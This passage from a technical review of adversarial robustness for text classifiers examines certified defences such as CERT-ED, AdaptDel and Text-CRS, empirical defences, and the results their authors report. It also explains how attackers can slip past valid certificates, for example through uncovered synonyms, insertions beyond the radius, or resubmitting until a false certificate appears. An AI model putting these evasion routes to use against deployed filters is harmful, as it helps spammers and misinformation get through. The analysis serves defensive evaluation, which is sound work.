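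$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 > 2(1 - p^r), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p^r > \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu_1}{2}.$$

Since $p$ is below one, $p^r$ shrinks as $r$ grows. Taking the logarithm and rounding down gives the largest number of substitutions for which the leading class is guaranteed not to change.

If the attacker inserts a word, changing "claim your prize" to "claim your free prize", a copy of the longer message lacks "free" with probability $p$, and such copies follow the same distribution as copies of the original. The leading class therefore keeps at least $p\mu_1$ of the vote, while the runner-up has at most $p\mu_2 + 1 - p$. If the attacker deletes a word, the same argument applies with the two texts swapped, since some copies of the original will have lost that word by chance. A substitution is the worst case because each text contains a word that the other lacks. A radius that is safe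 for substitutions is therefore safe for any mixture of the same number of edits.

For $p = 0.9$ and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the fraction is $(2 + 0.05 - 0.95)/2 = 0.55$. Its logarithm to base 0.9 is 5.67, so the certified radius is 5. If the attacker could insert and delete words but not substitute them, the same vote shares would give a certified radius of 6.

More lopsided votes barely increase the radius. Even with shares of 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.5, the logarithm is 6.58, and the radius is only 6. If an attacker substitutes seven words, at least one of the new words appears in 52% of the copies, which is enough to outvote the rest. The deletion rate therefore limits the radius whatever the vote shares are. The limit is 3 edits at a rate of 80%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. At 50%, certifying even one edit would require perfect vote shares, which a finite sample cannot establish.

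Here, an edit is a change to one item between spaces. Misspelling a word counts as one edit, however many of its letters change. Splitting a word in two with a space counts as two edits, as does moving a word to another place. Dividing the text into characters instead would give a radius measured in characters.

### What CERT-ED certifies

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on five datasets, including Spam-assassin (emails) and both LUN and SatNews (which contain unreliable news). For each dataset they highlight the best of three deletion rates. The last two columns come from a further test in which they deleted 99% of the words.

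| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without defence (%) | Accuracy with CERT-ED (%) | Median radius | Accuracy at 99% deletion (%) | Median radius at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.84 | 93.33 | 2 | 25.05 | 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47 | 88.26 | 2 | 68.02 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02 | 97.81 | 6 | 84.19 | 25 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16 | 98.28 | 6 | 86.89 | 19 |
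| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22 | 92.07 | 8 | 85.81 | 16 |

On Spam-assassin and LUN, the median radius equals the maximum the formula allows at a 90% rate. Because the formula, not the classifier's confidence, limits the certificate, a higher rate should help. At 95%, the median radius rose to 10 on both datasets, while accuracy stayed at 97.81% on Spam-assassin and fell to 96.11% on LUN.

AG News items are too short to allow as much deletion. An average item keeps about eight words at a deletion rate of 80% and four at 90%. The median radius reached three at 90%, with 91.72% accuracy. Raising the rate to 95% left the radius at three and lowered accuracy to 87.75%. At 99%, the average copy keeps less than one word, and the classifier does no better than guessing among the four topics.

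IMDB reviews are as long as the emails, but their median radius at the same rate is 2 instead of 6, so fewer than half of them are certified against three edits. By the formula, a radius of exactly 2 means the winning label had between about 69% and 77% of the vote. Random deletion evidently removes the words that the classifier needs to label many reviews.

A small radius is not always a fault in the classifier, because without a synonym list the perturbation set includes edits that reverse the meaning of a text, such as inserting "not" before "good". A certificate for one edit would guarantee the wrong label for the changed sentence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks. They contrast sentiment, which may depend on one adjective, with fake news, where the evidence is usually spread over the whole article. Certificates against arbitrary edits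 are better suited to tasks like fake news detection.

CERT-ED with a 90% deletion rate fell from 92.0% to 56.1% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, which may make more edits than the certificates cover.

### Counting texts instead of words

A radius of six in RanMASK does not mean the same as a radius of six in CERT-ED, because only CERT-ED's set contains insertions and deletions. To compare them, Huang and colleagues use certified cardinality, the number of different texts that a certificate covers. For RanMASK, with $h$ words in the text and $V$ in the vocabulary, this is

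$$\sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{h}{i}(V-1)^i.$$

Each term counts the ways to pick $i$ positions and put a different word in each. With a vocabulary of 50,265 items, a 38-word text has about $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ versions within two substitutions. The exact number for CERT-ED takes a lot of computation, so Huang's group uses a lower bound, which is typically about a tenth of the exact number.

On AG News at an 80% rate, both methods have a median radius of two, and the median cardinality is $10^{12.25}$ for RanMASK and at least $10^{12.65}$ for CERT-ED. Insertions and deletions therefore add less to the count than one might expect, because so many substitutions are already possible.

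A small increase in radius greatly increases cardinality, the number of versions of a text that a certificate covers. On SatNews at a 95% rate, RanMASK has a median radius of 7 and a median cardinality of $10^{47.09}$, while CERT-ED has a median radius of 8 and a median cardinality of at least $10^{54.76}$. In a text of 385 words, going from seven substitutions to eight multiplies the number of versions by about 2.4 million, which accounts for most of the difference between the exponents. Nearly all of these versions are gibberish, since any item in the vocabulary may fill any position. Cardinality can rank two certificates but is a poor guide to how many plausible attacks they stop.

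CERT-ED had the better combination of accuracy and cardinality on the four datasets with longer texts. RanMASK did better on AG News at rates of 90% and above. Huang and colleagues suggest that masking helps with short texts because it preserves the positions of the remaining words, but that the many placeholders in long texts may confuse the classifier. On IMDB at a 95% rate, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50%, while CERT-ED's was 85.58%.

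### A deletion rate that follows length: AdaptDel

A single deletion rate suits few texts. One that leaves enough of a short message for the classifier to read will cap the radius of a long article well below what its votes could support. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore make the rate depend on the length $|x|$ of the text:

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right).$$

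They choose $k$ so that a text of average length gets the minimum rate $p_{\min}$. Shorter texts get that rate too, since a lower one could leave them with no certificate. Longer texts get a higher rate, so that a copy keeps about $k$ words on average.

For example, if the average length is 228 words and the minimum deletion rate is 90%, $k$ is 22. A 100-word email still loses 90% of its words, but a 1,000-word email loses 97.8%, so its copies keep 22 words on average instead of 100. Under CERT-ED's formula, a fixed rate of 97.8% would raise the cap from 6 edits to 31.

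CERT-ED's formula does not apply directly to AdaptDel, because inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length and therefore its deletion rate. The original and altered texts may then produce the same shortened copy with different probabilities. AdaptDel's proof starts from the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. It then bounds the worst vote that any classifier consistent with the observed shares could produce. The bound depends only on the two texts' lengths, the length of the shared sequence and the vote shares, so the algorithm does not need to examine individual altered texts. For each radius, it checks every way of dividing the edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions (28 combinations for six edits), and stops if one of them might let the runner-up catch up.

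A variant called AdaptDel+ groups texts by length and uses the training data to search for the best number of words to keep in each group.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions on Spam-assassin, LUN, IMDB and a five-rating set of Yelp reviews. Accuracy on unaltered texts was at most two points below that of CERT-ED and RanMASK. The median certified cardinality, which is the number of texts in the certified region, rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, while the mean certified radius rose by a little over 50% on average.

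The earlier CERT-ED results help translate cardinality into a number of edits. On Spam-assassin, raising the deletion rate from 90% to 95% increased the median radius from 6 to 10 and the median cardinality from $10^{38.66}$ to $10^{67.04}$. Four more edits added 28 orders of magnitude, so a gain of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to perhaps four or five more words, which is useful but far less dramatic than the headline number.

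All three methods need thousands of classifications for each certificate, which makes them much slower than interval bounds. With 5,000 copies per text, CERT-ED took 3.3 seconds for an average IMDB review and RanMASK took 13.3. CERT-ED was faster because deletion makes the copies shorter. Huang and colleagues cite an edit-distance certificate by Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2024) that needs no random copies, but note that it works only for convolutional networks and gives much weaker guarantees.

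AdaptDel's gains are largest for long texts. Its results were mixed on the shorter half of the Yelp reviews, as expected, because it leaves the deletion rate unchanged for texts up to the average length. Short texts remain hard for every certificate of this kind. CERT-ED's median radius on AG News never exceeded three, well below the number of words TextFooler typically changes in a short news item.

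## The case for testing: defences judged by the attacks they resist

CERT-ED with a 90% deletion rate has a certified accuracy of zero at nine edits, a typical number for TextFooler on a short news item. Yet it still classified 56.1% of AG News items correctly under TextFooler, so such a low bound gives little idea of what attackers achieve.

A high certified accuracy can mislead as well. SAFER reached 87.35% on IMDB with its own synonym lists. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list its IMDB accuracy as 9.5% under TextFooler's default settings, which allow other substitutes. An undefended BERT scored 10.3% under the same attack. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, found a similar result on SST-2, with 7.58% for SAFER and 6.32% for no defence. However, they may have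 tested SAFER's underlying classifier without its vote. Voting over many copies takes much longer than a single classification, yet they measured no extra running time.

Making robustness provable also lowers accuracy and takes more computing time. In Bouri and Saoud's tests, training with interval bounds lowered a recurrent network's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89.1% to 77.6%. On Yahoo! Answers, where the classifier sorts questions into ten topics, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 54.3%. ATFL, a defence without certificates, scored 85.1% on IMDB and 73.6% on Yahoo! Answers.

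Tests can also measure robustness to changes that no practical certificate covers. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, catalogue ten ways of altering the characters in a word, such as removing the vowels, inserting punctuation, respelling by sound and swapping letters for lookalikes. They argue that ordinary social media users are more likely to make these changes than to use synonym attacks, which require knowledge of the classifier or unlimited queries. RoBERTa lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the sentence pairs of SNLI when a fifth of the words contained lookalike letters.

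### Training on attacked texts

Goyal and colleagues sort defences into adversarial training, perturbation control, and certification. In the simplest kind of adversarial training, the defender runs an attack on the training texts, gives each altered text the label of its original, and trains the classifier on the original and altered texts together.

Wang and colleagues added one to four altered copies of each SST-2 training sentence. BERT became more robust as the training set grew, but the improvement levelled off once the set was four or five times its original size. A likely explanation, from *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is that robustness depends on how diverse the examples are, which leaves the classifier vulnerable to unknown attacks. Further copies from the same attack add little diversity.

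### Searching among word vectors

Running a text attack during training is slow because the attack must try one substitute after another. A second kind of adversarial training works on the word vectors instead, where the defender can use calculus to find a harmful change. It solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(v(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

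Here $v(x_i)$ stands for the word vectors of text $x_i$, $\delta$ for a shift of at most $\epsilon$, and $L$ for the loss. The inner search looks for the shift that raises the loss most, and the outer search adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss under that shift.

The inner search in projected gradient descent (PGD) starts with a small shift and calculates the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It takes a step in that direction, pulls the shift back if it has gone beyond $\epsilon$, and repeats. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so five steps and a weight update should require about six times as much computation as ordinary training. Wang and Lin measured a factor of 6.3 on SST-2, and factors of 4.1 and 10.2 on two other datasets.

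A shifted vector usually corresponds to no word, so the classifier trains on inputs that no attacker can submit. The search may also be weaker than its stated limit suggests. Wang and Lin set a limit of 1 but used an initial magnitude of 0.05 and five steps of 0.03, so if these numbers are lengths, the search can never go beyond 0.2.

Two related defences, ASCC and DNE, search only among blends of the vectors for each word's synonyms. This keeps the shifts closer to real substitutions, but the defender again needs a synonym list.

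### Synonym encoding

Synonym encoding gives every word in a group of synonyms the same vector. If "film" and "movie" share a vector, swapping them doesn't change the network's input, so no attack can benefit from the swap. But the classifier also loses any information in the choice between the two words.

Synonym groups are hard to draw because, as Jia and colleagues found, chains of near-synonyms can link "good" to "terrible". An encoder must break such chains somewhere, and a swap across a break still changes the input. Bouri and Saoud tested one encoder, SEM, with a convolutional network on IMDB. Without a defence, the network's accuracy was 89.7% on unaltered reviews and at most 2.6% under three substitution attacks. With SEM, it was 87.6% on unaltered reviews and between 61.5% and 63.5% under the same attacks. SEM therefore blocked most of the attacks while lowering accuracy on unaltered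 reviews by 2.1 percentage points, but many successful substitutions evidently crossed its group boundaries.

TextShield (Shen and colleagues) repairs suspicious texts. It measures how strongly each word affects the prediction, and a small network uses these measurements to flag texts that may have been attacked. TextShield then replaces the most influential words in a flagged text with their most frequent synonyms and classifies the result.

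### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin excluded defences that need a synonym list and compared eight others on six datasets. MR and SST-2 contain sentences from film reviews. In MRPC, the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in SciTail, whether one follows from the other. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

Three of the defences, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, search among word vectors during training. The others change the training loss to discourage overconfidence:

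- Flooding-X stops the loss from falling below a set level.
- Standard label smoothing (SLS) has the network aim for less than full confidence in the correct label, and adversarial label smoothing (ALS) is a variant of it.
- TTSO divides the network's scores by a "temperature" of 10 during training, before converting them to probabilities.
- TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own variant, adjusts this temperature for each text.

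They attacked each full test set, whereas many papers attack only a sample. They used TextFooler and TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with synonyms, both at their default settings. The paper mentions three attacks but reports results for only these two. The table shows some of the results for RoBERTa, with all figures except training time in per cent.

| Defence | SST-2, no attack | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, TextBugger | MRPC, TextFooler | SciTail, TextFooler | Training time on SST-2 |
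|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79 | 7.80 | 31.52 | 6.09 | 42.80 | 1 |
| PGD | 94.29 | 8.79 | 34.21 | 5.28 | 43.27 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 95.11 | 6.43 | 36.90 | 6.38 | 44.21 | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 95.17 | 9.23 | 37.40 | 9.97 | 46.38 | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 94.95 | 5.44 | 29.65 | 4.75 | 43.32 | 1.2 |
| SLS | 94.34 | 11.64 | 44.81 | 9.22 | 45.58 | 1.1 |
| ALS | 94.51 | 23.50 | 52.50 | 10.61 | 44.17 | 1.2 |
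| TTSO | 94.67 | 45.63 | 56.84 | 46.38 | 51.27 | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 94.78 | 48.93 | 59.91 | 50.43 | 53.23 | 1.1 |

Across four models, four datasets and two attacks, TTSO++ came first in all 32 comparisons and TTSO came second in 31. Label smoothing usually came third on the film-review sentences. The defences that search among word vectors took the most computing time and often gained only a point or two. Flooding-X sometimes did worse than no defence.

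The ranking was less clear on the common-sense tests, where Wang and Lin ran only TextFooler on RoBERTa. TTSO++ raised accuracy under attack from 57.98% to 63.01% on SIQA, where TAVAT reached 62.33%. On CSQA, TTSO++ raised it from 48.24% to 50.89%.

TTSO++'s lead over TTSO, at most about four points on the first four datasets, is probably not meaningful. Its temperature for a text is

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p),$$

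where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. With two labels, the entropy is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so $T$ always lies between 10 and 10.35. Such a small adjustment can hardly explain a consistent gain, and results for the same defence can vary by more than four points. Flooding-X with BERT on SST-2 kept 11.64% under TextFooler in this benchmark, but 4.12% in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

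Both temperature methods lead the rest by far more than this explanation can account for, often by 30 points or more. It is harder to establish whether that lead represents robustness. Wang and Lin themselves warn that extreme confidence can create an "illusion of robustness", because an attack has nothing to guide its search when the scores barely move. They describe no attack adapted to temperature scaling.

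The benchmark leaves out generative language models on the grounds that they were less accurate on unaltered texts. This was true of the small models Wang and Lin ran, such as Llama 3 8B, which scored 89.46% on SST-2. But their comparison also includes a published figure of 98% for ChatGPT-3.5 with five examples in its prompt, higher than that of any classifier in the benchmark.

### Removing a principal component

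PURE, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, uses no attacked texts. The last layer of a model such as BERT produces one vector per word, and PURE collects these vectors in a matrix $X$. It finds the direction $v_1$ along which the matrix is largest, the first principal component, and removes everything that lies along it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}.$$

A pooling step then combines the vectors into one for the whole text, and training proceeds as usual. The vectors for very common words tend to line up with the dominant direction. The hypothesis is that attackers exploit this direction, and that spreading the vectors more evenly leaves fewer weak spots.

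Wang and colleagues tested PURE with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS. On SST-2, PURE raised BERT's accuracy from 6.32% to 30.37% under TextFooler, from 30.37% to 47.17% under TextBugger and from 13.78% to 36.02% under PWWS. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 92.09% to 90.88%. On SUBJ, where the task is to tell opinions from facts, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 25.30% to 67.85%. Training took 1.2 times as long as usual, and classification took 1.1 times as long.

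The paper's own experiments cast doubt on the explanation. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 10.27% when the component was removed without the new pooling step, and 16.09% with the pooling step alone. PURE also finds the component with a randomized calculation. On MRPC, accuracy under TextFooler was 2.32% without a defence, 3.86% with an exact calculation and 17.22% with the randomized one. Much of the protection may therefore come from noise that disrupts the attack's search. An attacker might overcome this by repeating each query and averaging the answers.

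PURE was less effective on Qwen2.5, a more recent generative model. Removing one component raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.66% to 9.06%, and removing three raised it to 13.18%. The comparison with other defences also omits TTSO and TTSO++. With BERT on SST-2, TTSO++ reached 43.27% accuracy under TextFooler in the benchmark, above PURE's 30.37%.

### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud train a network to react less to small changes in its input. A growth bound matrix $M$ limits how fast each output $F_i$ can change with each input number $x_j$. If the input shifts by $\delta$, the output then changes by a limited amount:

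$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

For example, with limits of 0.5 and 0.2 and shifts of 0.1 and 0.3, the output can change by at most $0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11$. The training loss includes the sum of all the entries of $M$, so the network learns to keep them small.

With a convolutional network on IMDB, the new method's accuracy was 90.2% on unaltered reviews, 76.3% under PWWS, 76.6% under a genetic attack and 84.3% under PSO, which searches with a swarm of candidate texts. Interval bounds gave 81.7% on unaltered reviews and about 76% under each attack. The new method is clearly better on unaltered reviews and under PSO, but its advantage under PWWS and the genetic attack is less than a point, too little to matter in a sample of 1,000 reviews.

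With word vectors from BERT, the method kept 90.6% accuracy on 500 reviews under TextFooler attack. Text-CRS, the best of the other defences compared, kept 84.4%. On S4, a newer kind of network for long sequences, accuracy under three attacks was only 42.6% to 52.6%.

Bouri and Saoud describe the 84.3% as "certified robust accuracy", 16.7 points above interval bounds. The figure is a test result, since it matches the accuracy under PSO, and 16.7 points is the gap between the two methods under that attack on a recurrent network. The inequality could support a certificate, but the paper's formulas cover only one layer or one step of a recurrent network. A proof for a whole review would have to carry the bound through the rest of the network.

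### Does robustness carry over to other attacks?

Critics of testing object that protection against one attack often fails against another. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, for example, training on one misspelling attack gave no protection against a second. Eger and Benz studied the question more systematically by training RoBERTa on the character attack they would test, on a single different attack, or on a mixture of all their attacks except the tested one. The table gives the average gain over training without attacked texts, in percentage points of the score on unaltered text.

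| Training data | Toxic comments | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Tagging parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested attack | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| A mixture without the tested attack | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| One other attack | 7 | 3 | 1 |

On sentence pairs, training on a single attack other than the one used in testing gave less than a sixth of the benefit of training on the test attack itself. On toxic comments it gave more than half, so the objection applies much more strongly to some tasks than to others.

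The usual reply is that training on varied attacks transfers better, and the mixture did beat a single different attack on all three tasks. It kept three quarters of the full benefit on toxic comments, half on sentence pairs and a quarter on tagging. But the test was fairly easy, because the mixture usually contained an attack much like the missing one. For example, when Eger and Benz left out the attack that shuffles a word's inner letters, the mixture still included the one that shuffles all its letters.

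In their detailed results for tagging, training on one attack mostly helped against similar ones, such as those that remove or replace characters. No other attack closely resembled respelling by sound. Training on any other single attack made the tagger slightly worse against it, and training on the mixture left performance against it almost unchanged.

Robustness can carry over well between attacks that make the same kind of change. ATFL trains on examples from one fast synonym substitution attack. In Bouri and Saoud's tests on IMDB, it raised a recurrent network's accuracy under three other synonym substitution attacks from below 2% to between 72.2% and 75.5%. These results are not evidence that it would also resist misspellings or rewritten sentences.

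Shen and colleagues left the tested attack out when they trained TextShield's detector. But for the test against the genetic attack, they trained it on PWWS, TextFooler and IGA, an improved version of that attack.

### What a claim about future attacks requires

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so a high average over several attacks doesn't show that a defence is robust. The share of texts that survive every attack can't exceed the share that survive the most effective one, which is 30.37% for PURE on SST-2. Adding another attack to the test can lower the share that survive them all but can't raise it.

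To claim robustness beyond the tested attacks, a defender must give evidence that future attacks will resemble them in the respects that matter. One way to get this evidence is to leave a whole family of attacks, such as every attack that respells words, out of training and then test on that family. Another is to stop changing the defence and then test it against attacks that other people publish later. The defender should also let people who know how the defence works try to break it.

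The 2025 results offer little evidence of this kind. TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS date from 2018 and 2019, so the designers of the new defences knew them well. Wang and Lin also checked their choice of temperature against the same two attacks they used for the ranking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover no attacks from after 2021 and call for broader tests.

A defender may instead explain why a whole class of attacks must fail. For example, synonym encoding maps every word in a synonym group to the same code, so swaps within the group do not change the classifier's input. An exact explanation amounts to a certificate, but only for the perturbation set it describes.

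## What a certificate leaves uncovered

An attacker can fool a certified classifier, even if the proof is correct, by submitting a text that the proof doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues introduce Text-CRS with a negative film review that begins "Good Story bad heroine". Small changes to this review show the main gaps.

### Ways past a valid certificate

Suppose a classifier labels the review correctly and has a certificate against synonym substitution. The certificate covers changing "bad" to "horrid", but not deleting "bad" or inserting "no" before it. Huang and colleagues point out that a single inserted word voids any substitution certificate.

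A certificate against arbitrary edits covers insertions, but only up to its radius. At a 90% deletion rate, CERT-ED's median radius is two edits on film reviews and six on emails. That is less than 1% of the words in an average review and 2.6% of the words in an average email.

A certificate that depends on synonym lists covers only the substitutions in those lists. Zhang's group takes its synonyms from GloVe, a published set of word vectors computed from web text. If the list for "bad" contains "poor" and "awful" but not "horrid", the certificate doesn't cover replacing "bad" with "horrid". An attacker doesn't need to know which synonyms are missing, because an attack program with its own dictionary will find some of them by accident.

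Finally, some texts have no certificate. With a 50% deletion rate, CERT-ED classified 94.34% of IMDB reviews correctly but could not certify any of them against a single edit. Text-CRS abstains when its lower bound on the winning vote is 50% or less, and someone must then decide whether to let the text through. Published certified accuracies are measured on test texts that nobody chose to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, whereas a spammer can try many wordings and send the one that the filter handles worst.

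### Certificates on wrong answers

An evaluator starts with an unaltered text, knows its correct label, and checks which altered versions the classifier still labels correctly. A spam filter in use, however, receives a text that an attacker may already have altered, and any certificate it computes applies to the neighbours of that received text.

Suppose the filter labels an email "not spam" with a certified radius of three. Every email within three edits then gets the same label. If an attacker produced this email with at most three edits, the original would also have been labelled "not spam", so the attack did not change the label. The label may still be wrong, either because the filter would have misjudged the original or because the attacker made more than three edits.

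Reasoning from the received text back to the original in this way works only if every change the perturbation set allows can also be reversed within the set. Edit distance meets this condition because deleting a word undoes an insertion, but synonym lists may not. Jia's interval bounds use up to eight of each word's nearest neighbours, and "horrid" may be among the eight nearest to "bad" while "bad" is only the twentieth nearest to "horrid". If an attacker replaced "bad" with "horrid", a certificate computed for the altered review would then not cover the original.

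The radius depends on the votes and not on the correct label, so a large radius isn't evidence that the answer is right. When Huang's group raised CERT-ED's deletion rate on film reviews from 90% to 99%, the median radius tripled while accuracy fell by 20 percentage points.

An attacker might even want a wrong answer with a certificate of its own, for instance to get past a filter that trusts only certified answers. Suppose that the original text has radius $r$ for the correct label and the altered text has radius $s$ for a wrong one. No text can lie within both radii, since it would need two labels. If the two texts were at most $r+s$ edits apart, some text on the shortest path between them would lie within both. The attacker must therefore make at least

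$$r + s + 1$$

edits. For an email with a radius of six, a wrong answer with a radius of three takes at least ten edits. Demanding large certificates thus makes the attack more expensive, but an email of a few hundred words has plenty of room for ten edits.

### What sampling adds to the conditions

Randomized smoothing adds conditions of its own because the defender estimates the vote from a random sample. Computing it exactly is impractical, since even a 50-word text has $2^{50}$ possible patterns of deleted words, about a million billion.

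CERT-ED certifies at 95% confidence, so up to 380 of the 7,600 AG News test items could receive false certificates on average. The true number is probably far lower, because an overestimated radius makes a certificate false only if some text within it changes the majority vote, and the formula already assumes the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes. Text-CRS uses 99.9% confidence and 100,000 copies per text, so each of its 500-text tests would contain at most 0.5 false certificates on average.

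These probabilities apply to the random draw of copies. If the defender draws new copies for every submission, an attacker can resubmit the same text until it is wrongly certified by chance. If the chance is 5% each time, the attacker has a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

The proof also applies to the majority vote over all possible copies, which nobody can compute exactly. Huang and colleagues used 4,000 copies to certify each text but, to save time, only 100 per prediction in their attack experiments.

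The difference between the ideal classifier and a vote among a finite number of copies matters most near the edge of the certified radius. At a deletion rate of 90%, a vote of 95% to 5% gives a radius of five substitutions. In the worst case, these reduce the winner's true share to 54% and raise its rival's to 46%. The ideal classifier still answers correctly, as certified, but a vote among 100 copies would choose the wrong label about 18% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 copies about 0.5% of the time.

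An attack that queries the classifier many times can succeed because of a single unlucky vote. On AG News, the CLARE attack made an average of 8,891 queries per text against CERT-ED. If each query draws new copies and the search stops at the first wrong answer, a 1% chance of an unlucky vote per query becomes a 99% chance of at least one over 500 queries. A classifier run with 100 copies can therefore misclassify altered texts inside the certified radius even though every certificate is true. Random scores can also mislead the attack's search, so the small sample may make the classifier look either less or more robust than it is. An evaluator who finds a successful attack inside the certified radius should classify the altered text again with many more copies before looking for an error in the proof.

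### Text-CRS: four kinds of edit, four radii

Text-CRS is an attempt to extend certificates beyond substitution. It gives every text the same number of slots, $n$, by padding the end of shorter texts with zero vectors and cutting off the end of longer ones.

The method then separates what the words are from where they stand. A matrix $w$ holds one vector per word, and a permutation matrix $u$ assigns each vector to a slot. The classifier reads the product $u \cdot w$. Each kind of edit changes one of these matrices or both:

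- Substitution replaces a word's vector with that of a synonym and leaves the order alone.
- Reordering moves vectors to other slots and leaves the vectors alone.
- Deletion turns a word's vector into padding and moves the padding to the end. To delete "bad" from "Good Story bad heroine", Text-CRS blanks the third slot, moves the blank to the end and moves "heroine" up by one.
- Insertion overwrites a vector at the end of the text with the new word's vector and moves it to its intended place.

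For each kind of edit, Zhang's group trains a classifier on a matching kind of random change and derives a radius from its votes. In the table, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. The example assumes a text of 50 words in 50 slots, a vote of 99% to 1%, and the strongest noise the group used with BERT for substitution and insertion.

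| Edit | Random change made to each copy | Radius | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replace words with synonyms, choosing close ones more often | $\max\left\{\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log(1-p_A+p_B)\right\}$ | 196 steps down the synonym lists |
| Reordering | Shuffle words within groups of $\lambda$ slots | $\lambda\,(p_A-p_B)$ | 49 slots of movement, if $\lambda = 50$ |
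| Insertion | Shuffle all words and add Gaussian noise to their vectors | $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$ | a distance of 3.5 between vectors |
| Deletion | Shuffle all words and turn each into padding with probability $p$ | largest $\delta$ with $\binom{z}{\delta} \le p_A/p_B$ | 1 deleted word |

These radii are in four different units. The substitution radius limits the attacker's total steps down the synonym lists, where replacing a word with its closest synonym counts as one step. With 196 steps, an attacker could replace all 50 words with their third-closest synonyms, which takes 150 steps, but not with their fourth-closest, which would take 200. The setting $\epsilon$ is 5 divided by the synonym list length (250 here), so longer lists give larger radii.

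The substitution proof makes the doubtful assumption that the random synonyms of the altered text are the original's synonyms moved along the same ranking. A defender who receives "horrid" can't know that it replaced "bad", and would presumably rank synonyms by their closeness to "horrid", which may differ from the ranking for "bad".

The reordering radius limits the total number of slots that words move. Swapping two neighbouring words counts as two, and moving the first of 50 words to the end counts as 98, because the other 49 words each move up by one. The insertion radius limits the distance between the new vectors and the vectors they displace. In the deletion formula, $z$ is the largest number of deletions with a binomial probability of at most $p_B$. Read literally, this makes $z$ equal to $n$ for any text of ordinary length, because deleting all $n$ words is extremely unlikely. Certifying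 against one deletion then requires $p_A/p_B$ to be at least $n$.

Inserting or deleting a word changes both the vectors and their order, so Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that combines two guarantees. If the prediction survives the change of order alone and the change of vectors alone, it also survives both together, provided that the random copies are complete shuffles. A complete shuffle makes every order equally likely, whatever order the text had before, so the attacker's reordering has no effect on the vote. Only the change of vectors remains, and the prediction is already guaranteed to survive that. Without a complete shuffle, a classifier could resist each change separately and still fail against both together.

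### The certified accuracies

Zhang and colleagues tested Text-CRS with BERT and an LSTM (a recurrent network) on AG News, Amazon product reviews and IMDB. The table gives the best certified accuracy, in per cent, among three noise levels.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | 91.79 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 88.6 | 91.2 |
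| AG News, BERT | 93.68 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Amazon, LSTM | 89.82 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 85.2 | 88.8 |
| Amazon, BERT | 94.35 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 86.17 | 84.0 | 88.8 | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| IMDB, BERT | 91.52 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 91.4 |

The 24 certified accuracies average 90.2%, only one point below the average accuracy without a defence. Several exceed the undefended classifier's ordinary accuracy. Chance may explain much of this, since each certified figure comes from 500 texts and has a margin of error of two or three points.

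These accuracies are hard to interpret because they come without a radius. Text-CRS certifies a text whenever the lower bound on the winning vote exceeds 50%, so the figures probably count certificates of any size. For a 50-word text with a vote of 51% to 49%, the reordering radius is at most one. Even swapping two neighbouring words has a distance of two, so the text would count as certified although its certificate covers no reordering.

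Zhang's group also plots certified accuracy at larger radii, where it declines and then drops abruptly to zero. The group tries to relate the insertion radius to distances between words. With the LSTM, a radius of 0.2 covers about 7% of the distances between a word and its three nearest neighbours. With BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of the distances to a word's five nearest neighbours and 11% of those to its 50 nearest. These percentages overstate the coverage against an attacker who may insert any word, since such an attacker is not limited to close neighbours.

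Text-CRS generally did better than SAFER and CISS on substitution, the only kind of edit with rival methods to compare against. The paper claims a lead in every setting, but its results include exceptions. With the strongest noise on IMDB, for example, CISS had a certified accuracy of 84.0% and Text-CRS 78.8%.

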